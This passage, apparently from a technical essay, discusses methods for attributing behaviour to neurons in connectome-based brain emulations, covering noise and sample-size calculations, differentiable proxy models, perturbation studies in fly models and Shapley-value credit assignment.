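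The main objection is that a spike count discards precise spike times, which some brains use. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within millisecond-scale periods after a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* cites earlier work in which first-spike times improved the decoding of whisker stimuli by 44% over spike counts. Single neurons can matter too, since stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex can make a whisker move, according to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*.

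London and colleagues favoured a rate code for the cortex but allowed an exception for large, fast rises in voltage, which they rarely saw in their recordings. The wider debate is still open, so an attribution method shouldn't assume that only rates matter. It doesn't have to, because the whisker experiments measure timing relative to a recent event. The delay between a touch and a neuron's first spike is a single number over a short window, and an investigator can average it over many runs. Exact spike-time gradients suit such a target as long as the spike doesn't disappear. Chaos does rule out the exact pattern of spikes across the network long after the event as a useful target.

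### Noise and repeated runs

If an emulation includes random processes, such as synapses that sometimes fail to transmit, two runs will differ even when nobody has changed anything. The investigator has to repeat the runs with and without the intervention and compare the averages. A deterministic emulation gives the same result every time it starts from the same state, but if it is chaotic, a single comparison may reflect an accident of that state. The investigator can deal with this by repeating the comparison from slightly different starting states and averaging in the same way.

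Suppose that a motor neuron's spike count varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5, and that silencing another neuron changes the average count by $\delta = 1$. The investigator accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a two-sided test, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of runs needed in each condition is:

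$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 25 \times 7.84}{1} \approx 390$$

Testing one neuron therefore takes about 780 runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a change of 5 spikes would take about 16 runs per condition. Detecting a change in a choice, such as a rise in the probability of a left turn from 50% to 60%, takes a similar number of runs to testing one neuron, about 385 per condition.

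A computer model allows a saving that an animal experiment doesn't. The investigator can use the same random numbers in both conditions, so that the same synapses fail at the same moments, and then compare the runs in pairs. Much of the noise cancels when one count is subtracted from the other. If the paired counts have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ and the number of pairs is:

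$$n_{pairs} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 390\,(1-\rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs are enough, or 80 runs instead of 780. With a correlation of 0.5, the investigator needs about 195 pairs.

Using the same random seed for two runs doesn't guarantee that their results will be highly correlated. Nolte and colleagues noticed that in their model an extra spike at a synapse used up a random number, which could change the outcome of the next spike there. They checked their results with a version of the synapse without randomness. Another solution is to assign each random number to a particular synapse and time step, so that an extra spike doesn't shift the rest of the sequence.

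Chaos can destroy the correlation even when runs use the same random numbers. In Nolte and colleagues' model, one extra spike made such runs diverge, though more slowly than runs with different random numbers. The voltages remained slightly more correlated in the end because some of the noise was still identical, but most of the benefit was lost. A shared stimulus doesn't restore that benefit, since the standard deviation of 5 already applies to runs with the same stimulus. A stimulus does help if it is strong enough to keep the silencing from spreading into unrelated activity.

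The length of the counting window can therefore determine whether matched random numbers are worth using. Suppose the investigator counts spikes for one second, and the paired runs vary together for the first 200 milliseconds and independently after that. If the variance builds up evenly over the second, the correlation between paired counts is 0.2 and the test still needs about 310 pairs. If the whole effect occurs in the first 200 milliseconds, counting only those spikes preserves it and removes nearly all the noise from the comparison, so a few pairs may be enough.

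## Differentiable models fitted to an emulation

If the target quantity is a rate or a choice, an explanation doesn't have to account for every spike. An investigator can train a separate differentiable model, called a proxy model, to predict that quantity, then differentiate the proxy instead of the emulation. Engineers use proxies in place of slow simulations, such as those of fluid flow, and call them surrogate models, a term unrelated to surrogate gradients. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that a proxy can obscure how inputs drive outputs, because it adds its own uncertainty and assumptions.

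A proxy's derivatives can be more useful than exact ones. In the rippled bowl of Metz and colleagues, for example, the exact slope can be as steep as 32 in either direction. A proxy made of the bowl alone, $(x/10)^2 + 0.1$, is never wrong by more than 0.1. Its slope at $x = 5$ is 0.1, which predicts a rise of 0.1 by $x = 6$, close to the bowl's actual rise of 0.11. But this also shows that a model can predict values well and still have completely different derivatives, which helps here but could be misleading in other cases.

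### Three kinds of proxy

A single-neuron proxy is a network trained to predict one neuron's voltage and outgoing spikes from its incoming spikes. To cover a whole emulation, the investigator would connect many proxies in the same way as the original neurons.

A rate proxy keeps the neurons and their wiring but gives each neuron a smooth firing rate instead of spikes. A stimulus-response proxy predicts activity or behaviour directly from the stimulus, and its internal units need not correspond to any neurons. An investigator can use it to score the parts of a stimulus, but can score neurons only by tying some of its units to them.

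Emulations made of smooth, detailed neurons, like those that Jaxley simulates, already have derivatives, so proxies are mainly of interest for LIF models. A LIF neuron under constant current shows what a rate proxy gains. With a threshold of 1 and a time constant $\tau$ of 10 milliseconds (ms), its firing rate is one divided by the time between spikes:

$$r(I) = \frac{1}{\tau \ln\frac{I}{I-1}} \ \text{ if } I > 1, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

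At a current of 1.5, the rate is 91 spikes per second and its slope is 110 spikes per second per unit of current. Raising the current by 0.1 should add 11.0 spikes per second, and it adds 10.9. The derivative of the spike count in a 100 ms window is zero at the same current.

This rate-based proxy can't explain why a neuron stayed silent when the current is below 1, because both the rate and its slope are zero there. It also ignores whether input spikes coincide. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, a resting neuron fires if one spike through 100 synapses and another through 80 arrive together, but not if they arrive 50 ms apart. The average input is the same in both cases, so a proxy that uses only average rates would predict the same output.

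### When a good prediction credits the wrong cause

Using a proxy means assuming that if the proxy predicts the emulation, the proxy's derivatives explain the emulation. This inference can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

Suppose that a motor neuron's firing rate $F$ depends only on neuron 1, so that $F = x_1$, where $x_1$ is neuron 1's rate. Neuron 2 has no effect on the motor neuron, but a single sensory neuron drives neurons 1 and 2 equally, so $x_2 = x_1$ in every training run. The investigator fits the proxy:

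$$\hat F = a\,x_1 + b\,x_2$$

Any weights with $a + b = 1$ predict the motor neuron perfectly. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the proxy's derivatives give all the credit to neuron 2, which does nothing. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero changes them equally and stops at one half each, so neuron 2 gets half the credit. More runs of the same sort wouldn't help, because all these weights would still fit equally well.

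Even an imperfect correlation can cause trouble. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, a proxy that uses only neuron 2 still explains 98% of the variance in $F$, which most investigators would consider a good fit.

Silencing neuron 2 in some training runs removes the ambiguity. In those runs $x_2 = 0$ and the motor neuron still fires at rate $x_1$, while the proxy predicts $a\,x_1$. Only $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ fit both the silenced and the normal runs. In this noiseless example, one silenced run is enough.

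The same ambiguity affects the wiring inside a circuit. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are both active in half of all trials and both silent in the rest. In one possible circuit, an outside input activates A, and A always activates B. In another, each area has its own independent input, which arrives in 29% of trials, and each area always activates the other. Both circuits produce the same recordings. But if an experimenter silences B, A is still active in 50% of trials in the first circuit and in only 29% in the second.

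In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested fitted networks on a realistic version of this problem. They built two circuits of 500 spiking neurons each, one with connections only from area A to area B and one with connections in both directions. Without perturbation, the circuits had nearly identical activity. The researchers recorded every neuron in 2,000 trials of each circuit and trained networks on half of those trials. They then compared each network with its circuit while activating or silencing area B. None of the training trials included such a perturbation.

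Some of the fitted networks had biological constraints. Each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory in all its connections, inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and the fitting favoured sparse connections between areas. The table gives the distance between the activity of area A in the fitted network and in the one-way circuit, where lower is better:

| Fitted network | Undisturbed trials | Area B perturbed |
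|---|---|---|
| Smooth units, no constraints | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| Spiking units, all constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Smooth units, all constraints | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Spiking units, excitatory and inhibitory roles not fixed | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The unconstrained network fitted the undisturbed trials best and the perturbed trials worst, so an investigator who chose a proxy by its accuracy on undisturbed trials would have picked the wrong one for predicting perturbations. When the group silenced area B, area A became active in every trial of the unconstrained network. The true frequency of area A becoming active did not change in the one-way circuit and fell by 3 percentage points in the other. Averaged over all the tests, the unconstrained network's error in predicting that frequency was 48.5%, compared with 7% for the constrained spiking network.

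The constrained network with smooth units predicted the perturbations about as well as the spiking version, which is encouraging for rate proxies. It did somewhat worse on the two-way circuit, at 0.46 against 0.28. These perturbations affected a whole area at once, so the result provides little evidence about perturbations in which the timing of single spikes matters.

Sourmpis and colleagues also tested whether a fitted network's gradients identify real causes. They used the gradients to choose a few neurons in a simulated mouse, stimulated those neurons briefly, and changed the mouse's jaw movement in the predicted direction. This is close to what someone explaining an emulation would want to do. But the simulated mouse was itself a fitted network of the same design, so the test was easier than it would be on an independently built emulation.

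### Training on perturbed runs

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, included perturbations in the training itself. In male flies, they silenced 23 types of neurons that carry visual signals from the optic lobe to the central brain, one type at a time, and recorded how the males courted females. Including controls, the data covered 459 pairs of flies.

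Their model is a stimulus-response proxy with 23 units in the middle, one for each silenced type. It takes a reconstruction of what the male saw over the last 300 ms and predicts his movements and song. Whenever a training example came from a male with a silenced type, the group set the corresponding unit to zero, a method it calls knockout training. The other units then had to predict the behaviour of a fly that lacked those neurons. Training discouraged them from carrying information that only the silenced neurons supply, because that would make the prediction worse.

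The training used no neural recordings, so the group could use recordings as an independent test. They measured the responses of five of the types to moving spots and to an artificial female. The matching units explained about 35% of the variation in the responses, after a correction for noise. Networks trained without knockouts, or with a randomly chosen unit set to zero, did worse. Ten networks trained from different starting points also agreed with one another more than networks trained in the other ways did.

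A figure of 35% leaves most of the response unexplained. Cowley and colleagues point out that the males courted freely during training but had their heads fixed during the recordings, which may account for part of the gap. When they used a weighted combination of all 23 units to predict each neuron type, the figure rose to about 65%, so the model contained more information about the neurons' responses than the one-to-one matching showed. The method also can't determine what a neuron type responds to if silencing it leaves the behaviour unchanged.

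An emulation could supply much better training data than living flies. An investigator could silence any neuron, record all the others, and train the proxy on the resulting changes in activity. This would help with neurons that have no visible effect on the fly's behaviour.

Silencing one neuron at a time would still leave some ambiguities. Suppose a motor neuron fires if either of two neurons is active, and both are active in every normal run. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so a proxy could fit these results with neither neuron affecting the motor neuron. Something similar happened in the model of Cowley and colleagues, where removing any single unit hardly reduced prediction accuracy, although most of the units contributed to courtship. To rule out such errors for every pair, the investigator would have to silence two neurons at a time, and the 172,433 units of the largest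 fly model form 14.9 billion pairs.

Silencing random groups of neurons reduces the number of runs needed. If each run silences a random 10% of the neurons, any given pair is silenced together in about 1% of runs, or about 100 times in 10,000 runs. But an emulation with a tenth of its neurons silenced may behave unlike the one the investigator wants to explain. Silencing smaller groups disturbs the emulation less but requires many more runs.

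The fly's wiring may make the problem smaller than one would expect from the number of pairs. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that the dynamics in its analysis are best described by small, independent groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. If this is right, an investigator could fit a separate proxy to each group and look for interactions mainly within groups. The paper adds that perturbation experiments have yet to establish how far signals spread through the fly brain.

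### Imitating a single neuron

Single-neuron proxies have the most impressive accuracy. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit could predict the neuron's output from the last 80 ms of input spikes. The learned weights were easy to read. They were positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, and they shrank exponentially for earlier inputs, at a rate that revealed the neuron's membrane time constant.

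They then imitated a detailed model of a large neuron from rat cortex, with branching dendrites and several kinds of ion channel, which took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. On inputs not seen in training, the network explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body and ranked moments with a spike above moments without one 99.1% of the time. When they removed the NMDA receptor, a type of synaptic receptor, from the detailed model, a much simpler network could imitate it, so they attribute most of the neuron's complexity to that receptor. The proxy did help explain the neuron, but the explanation came from changing the original model and fitting again, not from the proxy's derivatives.

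The neuron's inputs in these experiments were random, which reduces the risk that the proxy attributes one synapse's effect to another. But neurons in a working brain receive patterned input that random spikes may rarely resemble, so the proxy may be less accurate for such input.

*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared networks of several depths, all 128 units wide, and found that every one predicted a human neuron less accurately than the corresponding rat neuron. The human neurons have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

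A proxy that is accurate enough for one neuron may also be too inaccurate for a network. For the simple integrate-and-fire neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues set the proxy's threshold so that it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the one-millisecond intervals without one, or about two false spikes per second, though some of these may be real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late. If each of the 139,000 neurons in a fly brain had a proxy with this error rate, the network would produce about 278,000 false spikes per second. In a model that is silent without input, these could easily trigger further spurious activity.

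Connecting the proxies also brings back the original difficulty if each one converts its smooth spike probability into a spike before passing it on, because the network then has jumps again. If each proxy passes on the probability itself, the network has a true gradient, but the investigator would have to check that the network still behaves like the emulation.

### Keeping the wiring

The best-known model that keeps the wiring and drops the spikes is by Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. It represents 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage $V_i$ follows:

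$$\tau_i \dot V_i = -V_i + V_i^{rest} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\max(0, V_j) + e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the input from the image, which only the light-sensing cells receive. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the connectome's synapse count for that connection, multiplied by a strength and a sign shared by all connections between the same two cell types. This leaves only 734 free parameters. Many neurons in this part of the fly brain don't spike, so smooth units are more realistic here than elsewhere.

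Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model by backpropagation to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings from flies. They then compared its activity with the results of 26 earlier studies. Neurons in this system respond either to brightening or to darkening. The typical prediction across the ten best models was right for all 32 cell types whose response is known, and the best single model was right for 30.

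The group trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, but the wiring did not fully determine how the neurons behaved. The neuron type T4c responds to bright edges that move upwards. It did so in some of the models, but in others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the reversed preference were only 0.4% worse than the correct ones. The reversed models also swapped the roles of two neuron types that inhibit T4c, so that the type that should respond to brightening responded to darkening and vice versa. Attributions from these models would give different explanations of why T4c fired, and task performance would hardly help anyone choose between them.

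Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in general by training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" with the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared connections often did not determine the student's dynamics, even when the networks performed a specific task. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed the ambiguity, and the student's activity then matched the teacher's in neurons left out of the fit. Their theory can also rank neurons by how much recording each one would help.

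This seems to conflict with the experiment of Sourmpis and colleagues, in which the fitted networks learned the wrong mechanism despite recordings of all 500 neurons. The difference is probably that those networks had to learn the wiring, while Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks already had it. An investigator with an emulation has both the wiring and recordings of every neuron.

Connection strengths matter too. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained second networks with the same connections to do the same task. When only 10% of possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network has more ways to do the same task. When the second network also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation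 was above 0.9 at every density. An emulation stores these strengths, so a rate proxy can copy them. The proxy still needs smooth units that respond to those connections as the spiking neurons do.

Modellers have also begun to use mammalian wiring. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks based on a dataset from mouse visual cortex that combines the wiring, positions and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints. This is evidence that the wiring helps with the tasks, but the 50 fly models show that a model can perform a task well with the wrong mechanism.

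A proxy can also be built without further fitting, by copying the weights of a trained spiking network into a conventional one. Jung, Kuo and Allen proposed this in 2025, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks* (Jung, 2026) extends their work. The method explains the copy with estimated Shapley values, which measure an input's average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The copy was up to 87% accurate at detecting malicious network traffic, and its explanations agreed with those of an ordinary network used as a baseline. In a second study, on depression, the method picked out anxiety and diet, as earlier work had.

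These comparisons show that the explanations are plausible for the data. They are weaker evidence about the spiking network, since an ordinary network trained on the same data could find the same patterns even if the spiking network used different ones. A more direct check would be to remove the highly scored inputs from the spiking network itself and see whether its outputs change. Shapley values can also be estimated from outputs alone, so a small spiking network may not need a differentiable copy.

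### What a proxy should report

An investigator who publishes attributions from a proxy should first report how well it predicts perturbations that were not in its training data. Let $\Delta F_p$ be the change that perturbation $p$ causes in the emulation and $\Delta \hat F_p$ the change that the proxy predicts. A suitable measure is:

$$E = \frac{\sum_p \big(\Delta F_p - \Delta \hat F_p\big)^2}{\sum_p \big(\Delta F_p\big)^2}$$

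$E$ is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a proxy that always predicts no change. The comparison with a no-change proxy is necessary because silencing most neurons may do nothing. Suppose that, out of 1,000 neurons, 50 each lower a spike count by 10 when silenced and the rest have no effect. The no-change proxy is right for 95% of the neurons, but its $E$ is 1. A proxy that predicts a drop of 8 for the 50 neurons and no change for the others has an $E$ of 0.04. The test should include neurons that nobody silenced during training, not just new runs that silence the same neurons.

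The report should also give the error outside the training range, for example with stronger stimuli, longer runs or several neurons silenced at once. One demanding test is to compute the stimulus that the proxy predicts will excite a neuron most, then try it on the emulation or the animal. Lappalainen and colleagues searched video clips for such stimuli. T4c responds to bright edges, but the best stimulus for it began with a dark disc, followed by a bright edge moving upwards. A computed stimulus tends to exploit the proxy's errors, so a strong response to it is better evidence than another accurate prediction for an ordinary scene. However, this mainly tests the path from the stimulus to the neuron, and a proxy could pass even if it models the neurons in between incorrectly.

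A third figure is the share of the behaviour that the proxy leaves unexplained. Integrated gradients computed on a proxy add up to the change in the proxy's output, which may differ from the change in the emulation's output. If removing a stimulus lowers a motor neuron's spike count from 20 to 0 in the emulation but from 18 to 3 in the proxy, the scores add up to 15. The missing 5 spikes belong in the results as an unexplained remainder. Scaling up the scores to reach 20 would assign those spikes to causes without evidence. When the question is about a living brain, the emulation's own errors add to the proxy's. *Connectomes*, a review, describes a simulation built from a connectome as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics".

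Fitting the proxy several times from different starting points reveals some of the ambiguity. Averaging the resulting scores can hide it, because scores from models with opposite preferences would partly cancel. It is better to report each group of models separately, as Lappalainen and colleagues did. Fits can also agree and still be wrong. In the example of the two correlated neurons, every fit that started with both weights at zero would give half the credit to a neuron that does nothing.

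Another control is to refit the proxy with altered wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) sets up two such controls for a fly network of 45,669 neurons. One randomizes the connections but keeps their total number, and the other also keeps the number of connections each neuron has. If a rewired proxy predicts the emulation just as well, the original proxy's accuracy is not evidence that it uses the wiring as the emulation does.

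The proxy's error on neurons left unsilenced in training also determines whether it is worth building. If the investigator must silence every neuron before the proxy becomes reliable, those runs have already measured each neuron's effect, and the proxy's derivatives add little. The proxy saves work if it can train on a few thousand perturbations and then predict the effects of silencing the other hundred thousand or more neurons. None of the fitted models here has done this on a whole-brain spiking emulation.

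## Perturbing neurons and observing the result

An investigator can also do without a proxy and experiment on the emulation itself. The procedure is to choose a target quantity $F$, run the emulation, change something, run it again from the same starting state, and compare the two values of $F$. If the change is to silence neuron $i$, the neuron's score is:

$$\Delta F_i = F(\text{intact}) - F(i \text{ silenced})$$

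Each score requires one extra forward run and no derivative. It directly measures the effect of the investigator's change, so it is correct for that change as long as repeated runs average out any noise.

Silencing a neuron tests whether the target depends on it, while activating a neuron (making it fire when it otherwise would not) tests whether it can drive the target. Many neurons can drive a target that doesn't depend on them, so the two tests often identify different neurons.

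The computer can record every neuron at once, so a single run shows how perturbing one neuron affects all the others. This makes perturbation an efficient way to find out what a given neuron does, but not to find out which of 100,000 neurons made the fly turn left.

### Clamping, blocking and deleting

Researchers can disable a neuron in several ways. Clamping holds its voltage or firing rate at a fixed value, usually its resting value. Blocking its outgoing synapses lets it receive input and fire as usual, but no other neuron receives its spikes. Deletion removes the neuron and all its connections from the equations. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different interventions and uses the same one throughout its comparisons, because the results can differ.

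In the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues, all three have the same effect on the other neurons, because neurons in the model interact only through spikes over fixed connections. In more detailed emulations, the effects would differ. If two neurons have a direct electrical contact, current flows between them whenever their voltages differ, so a neuron clamped at rest would drain current from an active neighbour, while a deleted neuron would not. Blocking a neuron's output would also differ from clamping it if synapses change with experience, because a neuron with blocked output keeps spiking, so its incoming synapses can keep changing, while a clamped neuron never spikes.

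The difference also matters when the silencing is temporary. Suppose a neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest, and the inputs it receives during the silencing are enough to bring it to 5. Just after the silencing ends, a new input adds 3 millivolts. If the investigator had blocked only the neuron's output, its voltage reaches 8 millivolts above rest and it fires, but if they had clamped it at rest, its voltage reaches only 3 and it stays silent.

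In an emulation with fixed connections, the results of these interventions are more comparable to experiments that switch a neuron off briefly than to the permanent loss of a neuron in a living animal. The animal's brain may adapt to a permanent loss, which the emulation can't do.

### Activating and silencing neurons in the fly brain

Shiu and colleagues used both tests to find the neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar. Their target was the firing rate of the motor neuron MN9. When they drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes per second (Hz), 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons fired. A neuron that never fires has no effect on the others in this model, so silencing any of the remaining 126,945 would change nothing. One recorded run therefore cut the number of neurons worth silencing about 280-fold. In a brain with constant background activity, a single run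 would not narrow the list this way.

They took the 200 most active neurons and activated each one alone to see whether MN9 fired. Then they drove the sugar-sensing neurons at eight rates from 50 to 120 Hz and silenced each of the 200 in turn. They counted a neuron as required if silencing it reduced MN9's firing to 80% of normal or less at any of the eight rates. Forty-seven neurons responded to sugar and could drive MN9, but only 14 of them were also required. Silencing usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that more of the circuit's neurons can substitute for one another when the signal is strong.

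The group then compared the model's predictions with living flies, using light to activate or silence particular types of neuron:

| Prediction from the model | Tested in flies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the cell type extends the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| Activating the cell type has no such effect | 95 | 91 |
| Silencing the neuron weakens the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing the neuron does not weaken it | 5 | 4 |

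The first two rows come from a screen of 106 cell types. The model's predictions were correct for 101 of them (95%), but predicting no effect for every type would have been correct for 92. Excluding this screen lowers the share of all tested predictions that held up from 91% to 84%.

These experiments test the emulation, not the silencing scores. If silencing a neuron stops MN9 from firing in the model but not in the fly, the score still correctly describes the model.

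One of the errors shows that the model can miss the effect of releasing a neuron from inhibition. Activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis in real flies but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suggest that it inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which would otherwise hold back a neuron that drives MN9. Undriven neurons in the model are silent, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to lift.

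Silencing other neurons can explain why a neuron doesn't fire, which spike-time derivatives can't do. A group of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna makes 78 synapses onto aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. Driving these neurons hardly activates aBN1, either in the model or in living flies. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons together in the model, the same input did activate aBN1. Nobody had tried this in a fly when they published.

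Perturbation results also depend on the model's settings. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, ported the model to a graphics processor, left out connections with fewer than five synapses, and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the antennal lobe, the fly's first smell centre. This version fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues, partly reproduced 3, and failed to reproduce 2. Asis attributes one failure to leaving out the weak connections, which reduced the response to weak sugar, and could not explain the other.

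Asis ran only five of the benchmarks with the original connections and signs, and four passed. The fifth failed because a motor neuron's firing rate dipped by 5.2 Hz, more than the 2 Hz Asis had allowed in advance but no more than the usual variation between random seeds.

The weak connections could even change which neurons seemed responsible for the response. Asis trained the model by pairing an odour with punishment. Without the weak connections, the whole change in the response came from output neurons that promote approach. With them, neurons that promote avoidance also fired more, by 4.2 Hz compared with 0.1 Hz without them.

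### A map of which regions drive which

Perturbing whole regions gives a coarser picture in far fewer runs. Minnick and colleagues divided their model of the fly's brain and nerve cord into 24 regions, drove each in turn at 40 Hz, and recorded all the others. In 139 of the 552 ordered pairs of different regions, driving the first region made the second respond with at least 0.1 spikes per second per neuron.

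In 334 of the pairs, the first region has at least one direct synapse onto the second, so someone using only the wiring diagram would expect much more influence than the model shows. They would also miss some strong effects that need no direct synapse, such as smell receptors driving the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, at 33 Hz per neuron through the antennal lobe. Across the 334 pairs, response strength had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of excitatory synapses.

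Seven regions produced no response anywhere else. In three of these, most of the outgoing synapses are inhibitory, so their effects are hidden for the same reason Phantom's was. To map inhibition, an investigator would have to drive the rest of the network at the same time and look for decreases in activity.

### Why one-at-a-time silencing misleads

Silencing neurons one at a time gives no credit to either of two neurons if one alone is enough to make a motor neuron fire. An interaction term detects this error. Let $D$ be the loss in the target quantity after the neurons in brackets have been silenced. For neurons A and B:

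$$\gamma_{AB} = D(\text{none}) + D(A, B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

$D(\text{none})$ is zero if the comparison starts from the intact emulation. If the two neurons act independently, the loss from silencing both is the sum of the separate losses and $\gamma$ is zero. The table gives the results for three simple circuits in which the target falls from 1 to 0 when both neurons are silent:

| Circuit | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | $\gamma$ |
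|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both neurons are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Silencing one neuron at a time gives scores that add up to 0 in the first circuit and 2 in the second, although the total effect to be explained is 1 in both.

Minnick and colleagues found a large positive interaction between neuron types when they investigated why an odour activates so many of their spiking model's Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. They silenced 11 types of excitatory neuron in the antennal lobe. Silencing the type with the largest effect lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, and silencing any other type left it between 66% and 68%. Adding up the separate effects of the three types with the largest effects predicts a fall to 46%, but silencing those three together lowered the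 share to 25%. For all 11 types, the prediction was 40% and the result was 3%. Together, the 11 types were responsible for nearly all of the excess activity, although ten of them had little effect when silenced alone.

A whole fly brain has too many pairs to test all of them, and testing a random sample would mostly be a waste. Mahdavi and colleagues silenced 24 random pairs in a model of the fly's nerve cord and found an interaction of exactly zero in every case.

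### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit among neurons without singling out any particular pair. The procedure starts with all the neurons of interest silenced and restores them one at a time. Each neuron gets credit for the change in the target when it is restored. That change depends on which neurons have already been restored, so a neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

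In the circuit where either neuron is enough, A and B can return in two orders. Whichever returns first raises the target from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, because the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets an average credit of one half.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the formula in terms of sets instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

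Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $S$ runs over all sets of neurons without neuron $i$, $|S|$ is the size of the set, and $F(S)$ is the target quantity when only the neurons in $S$ are working. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the sets of size $|S|$, so every size gets equal weight.

The scores always add up to the difference between the target's value in the intact emulation and its value with all $n$ neurons silenced. Integrated gradients loses this property, called completeness, in a spiking network. The Shapley value keeps it even if the target jumps, because the separate changes in each order must add up to the whole change. Two neurons with identical effects also get equal scores, a neuron that never changes the target gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two targets are the sums of the scores for each. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

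However, a single score per neuron can't show how the neurons work together. Both neurons score one half in all three circuits in the table, whether they replace each other, need each other or act independently. Telling these cases apart still requires the interaction term.

The exact calculation is feasible only for small groups. It requires a run for every possible set of working neurons, which means 1,024 runs for 10 neurons and about a million for 20. Permutation sampling uses a random selection of orders instead:

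1. Put the neurons in a random order and silence them all.
2. Restore the first neuron, run the emulation, and credit that neuron with the change in the target.
3. Continue down the list until every neuron is working again.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each neuron's credits.

Each order takes about as many runs as there are neurons and provides one sample for each neuron. In the circuit where either neuron is enough, each sample is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.05. For the 200 candidates that Shiu and colleagues tested, 100 orders would take about 20,000 runs for one stimulus, compared with 200 for silencing each neuron once. Treating each cell type as a single unit would reduce the number of runs.

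Another problem is that many of these runs simulate a badly damaged brain. In a random order, a neuron is equally likely to return at any position, so about half of its samples come from runs in which most of the other neurons are still silent. Its score may therefore largely reflect what it does in conditions that the living brain never experiences. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that switching units off independently with a fixed probability instead leaves about the same number working in nearly every run. An investigator could stay close to the intact emulation this way, for example by silencing 5% of neurons at a time, but the scores would no longer be guaranteed to add up to the total.

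These methods have mostly been used on artificial networks. *HINT* (2022) samples combinations of neurons to estimate how much each one contributes to recognising a concept, because reading the contributions from the weights of a trained classifier would assume that the neurons act independently. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis, which removes many combinations of units from a trained network and estimates each unit's contribution from the results. The paper extends the analysis to outputs with many parts, so in a network that generates pictures of faces, each unit gets a score for every pixel.

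The same extension would suit an emulation. Each neuron could have a score for every 10 milliseconds of a motor neuron's activity, instead of one score for the motor neuron's total spike count. This would take no additional runs, since the computer can record the full time course in every run. Such experiments are also much easier in an emulation than in an animal, because nobody can switch arbitrary combinations of an animal's neurons off and on again thousands of times.

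### The circuit for walking

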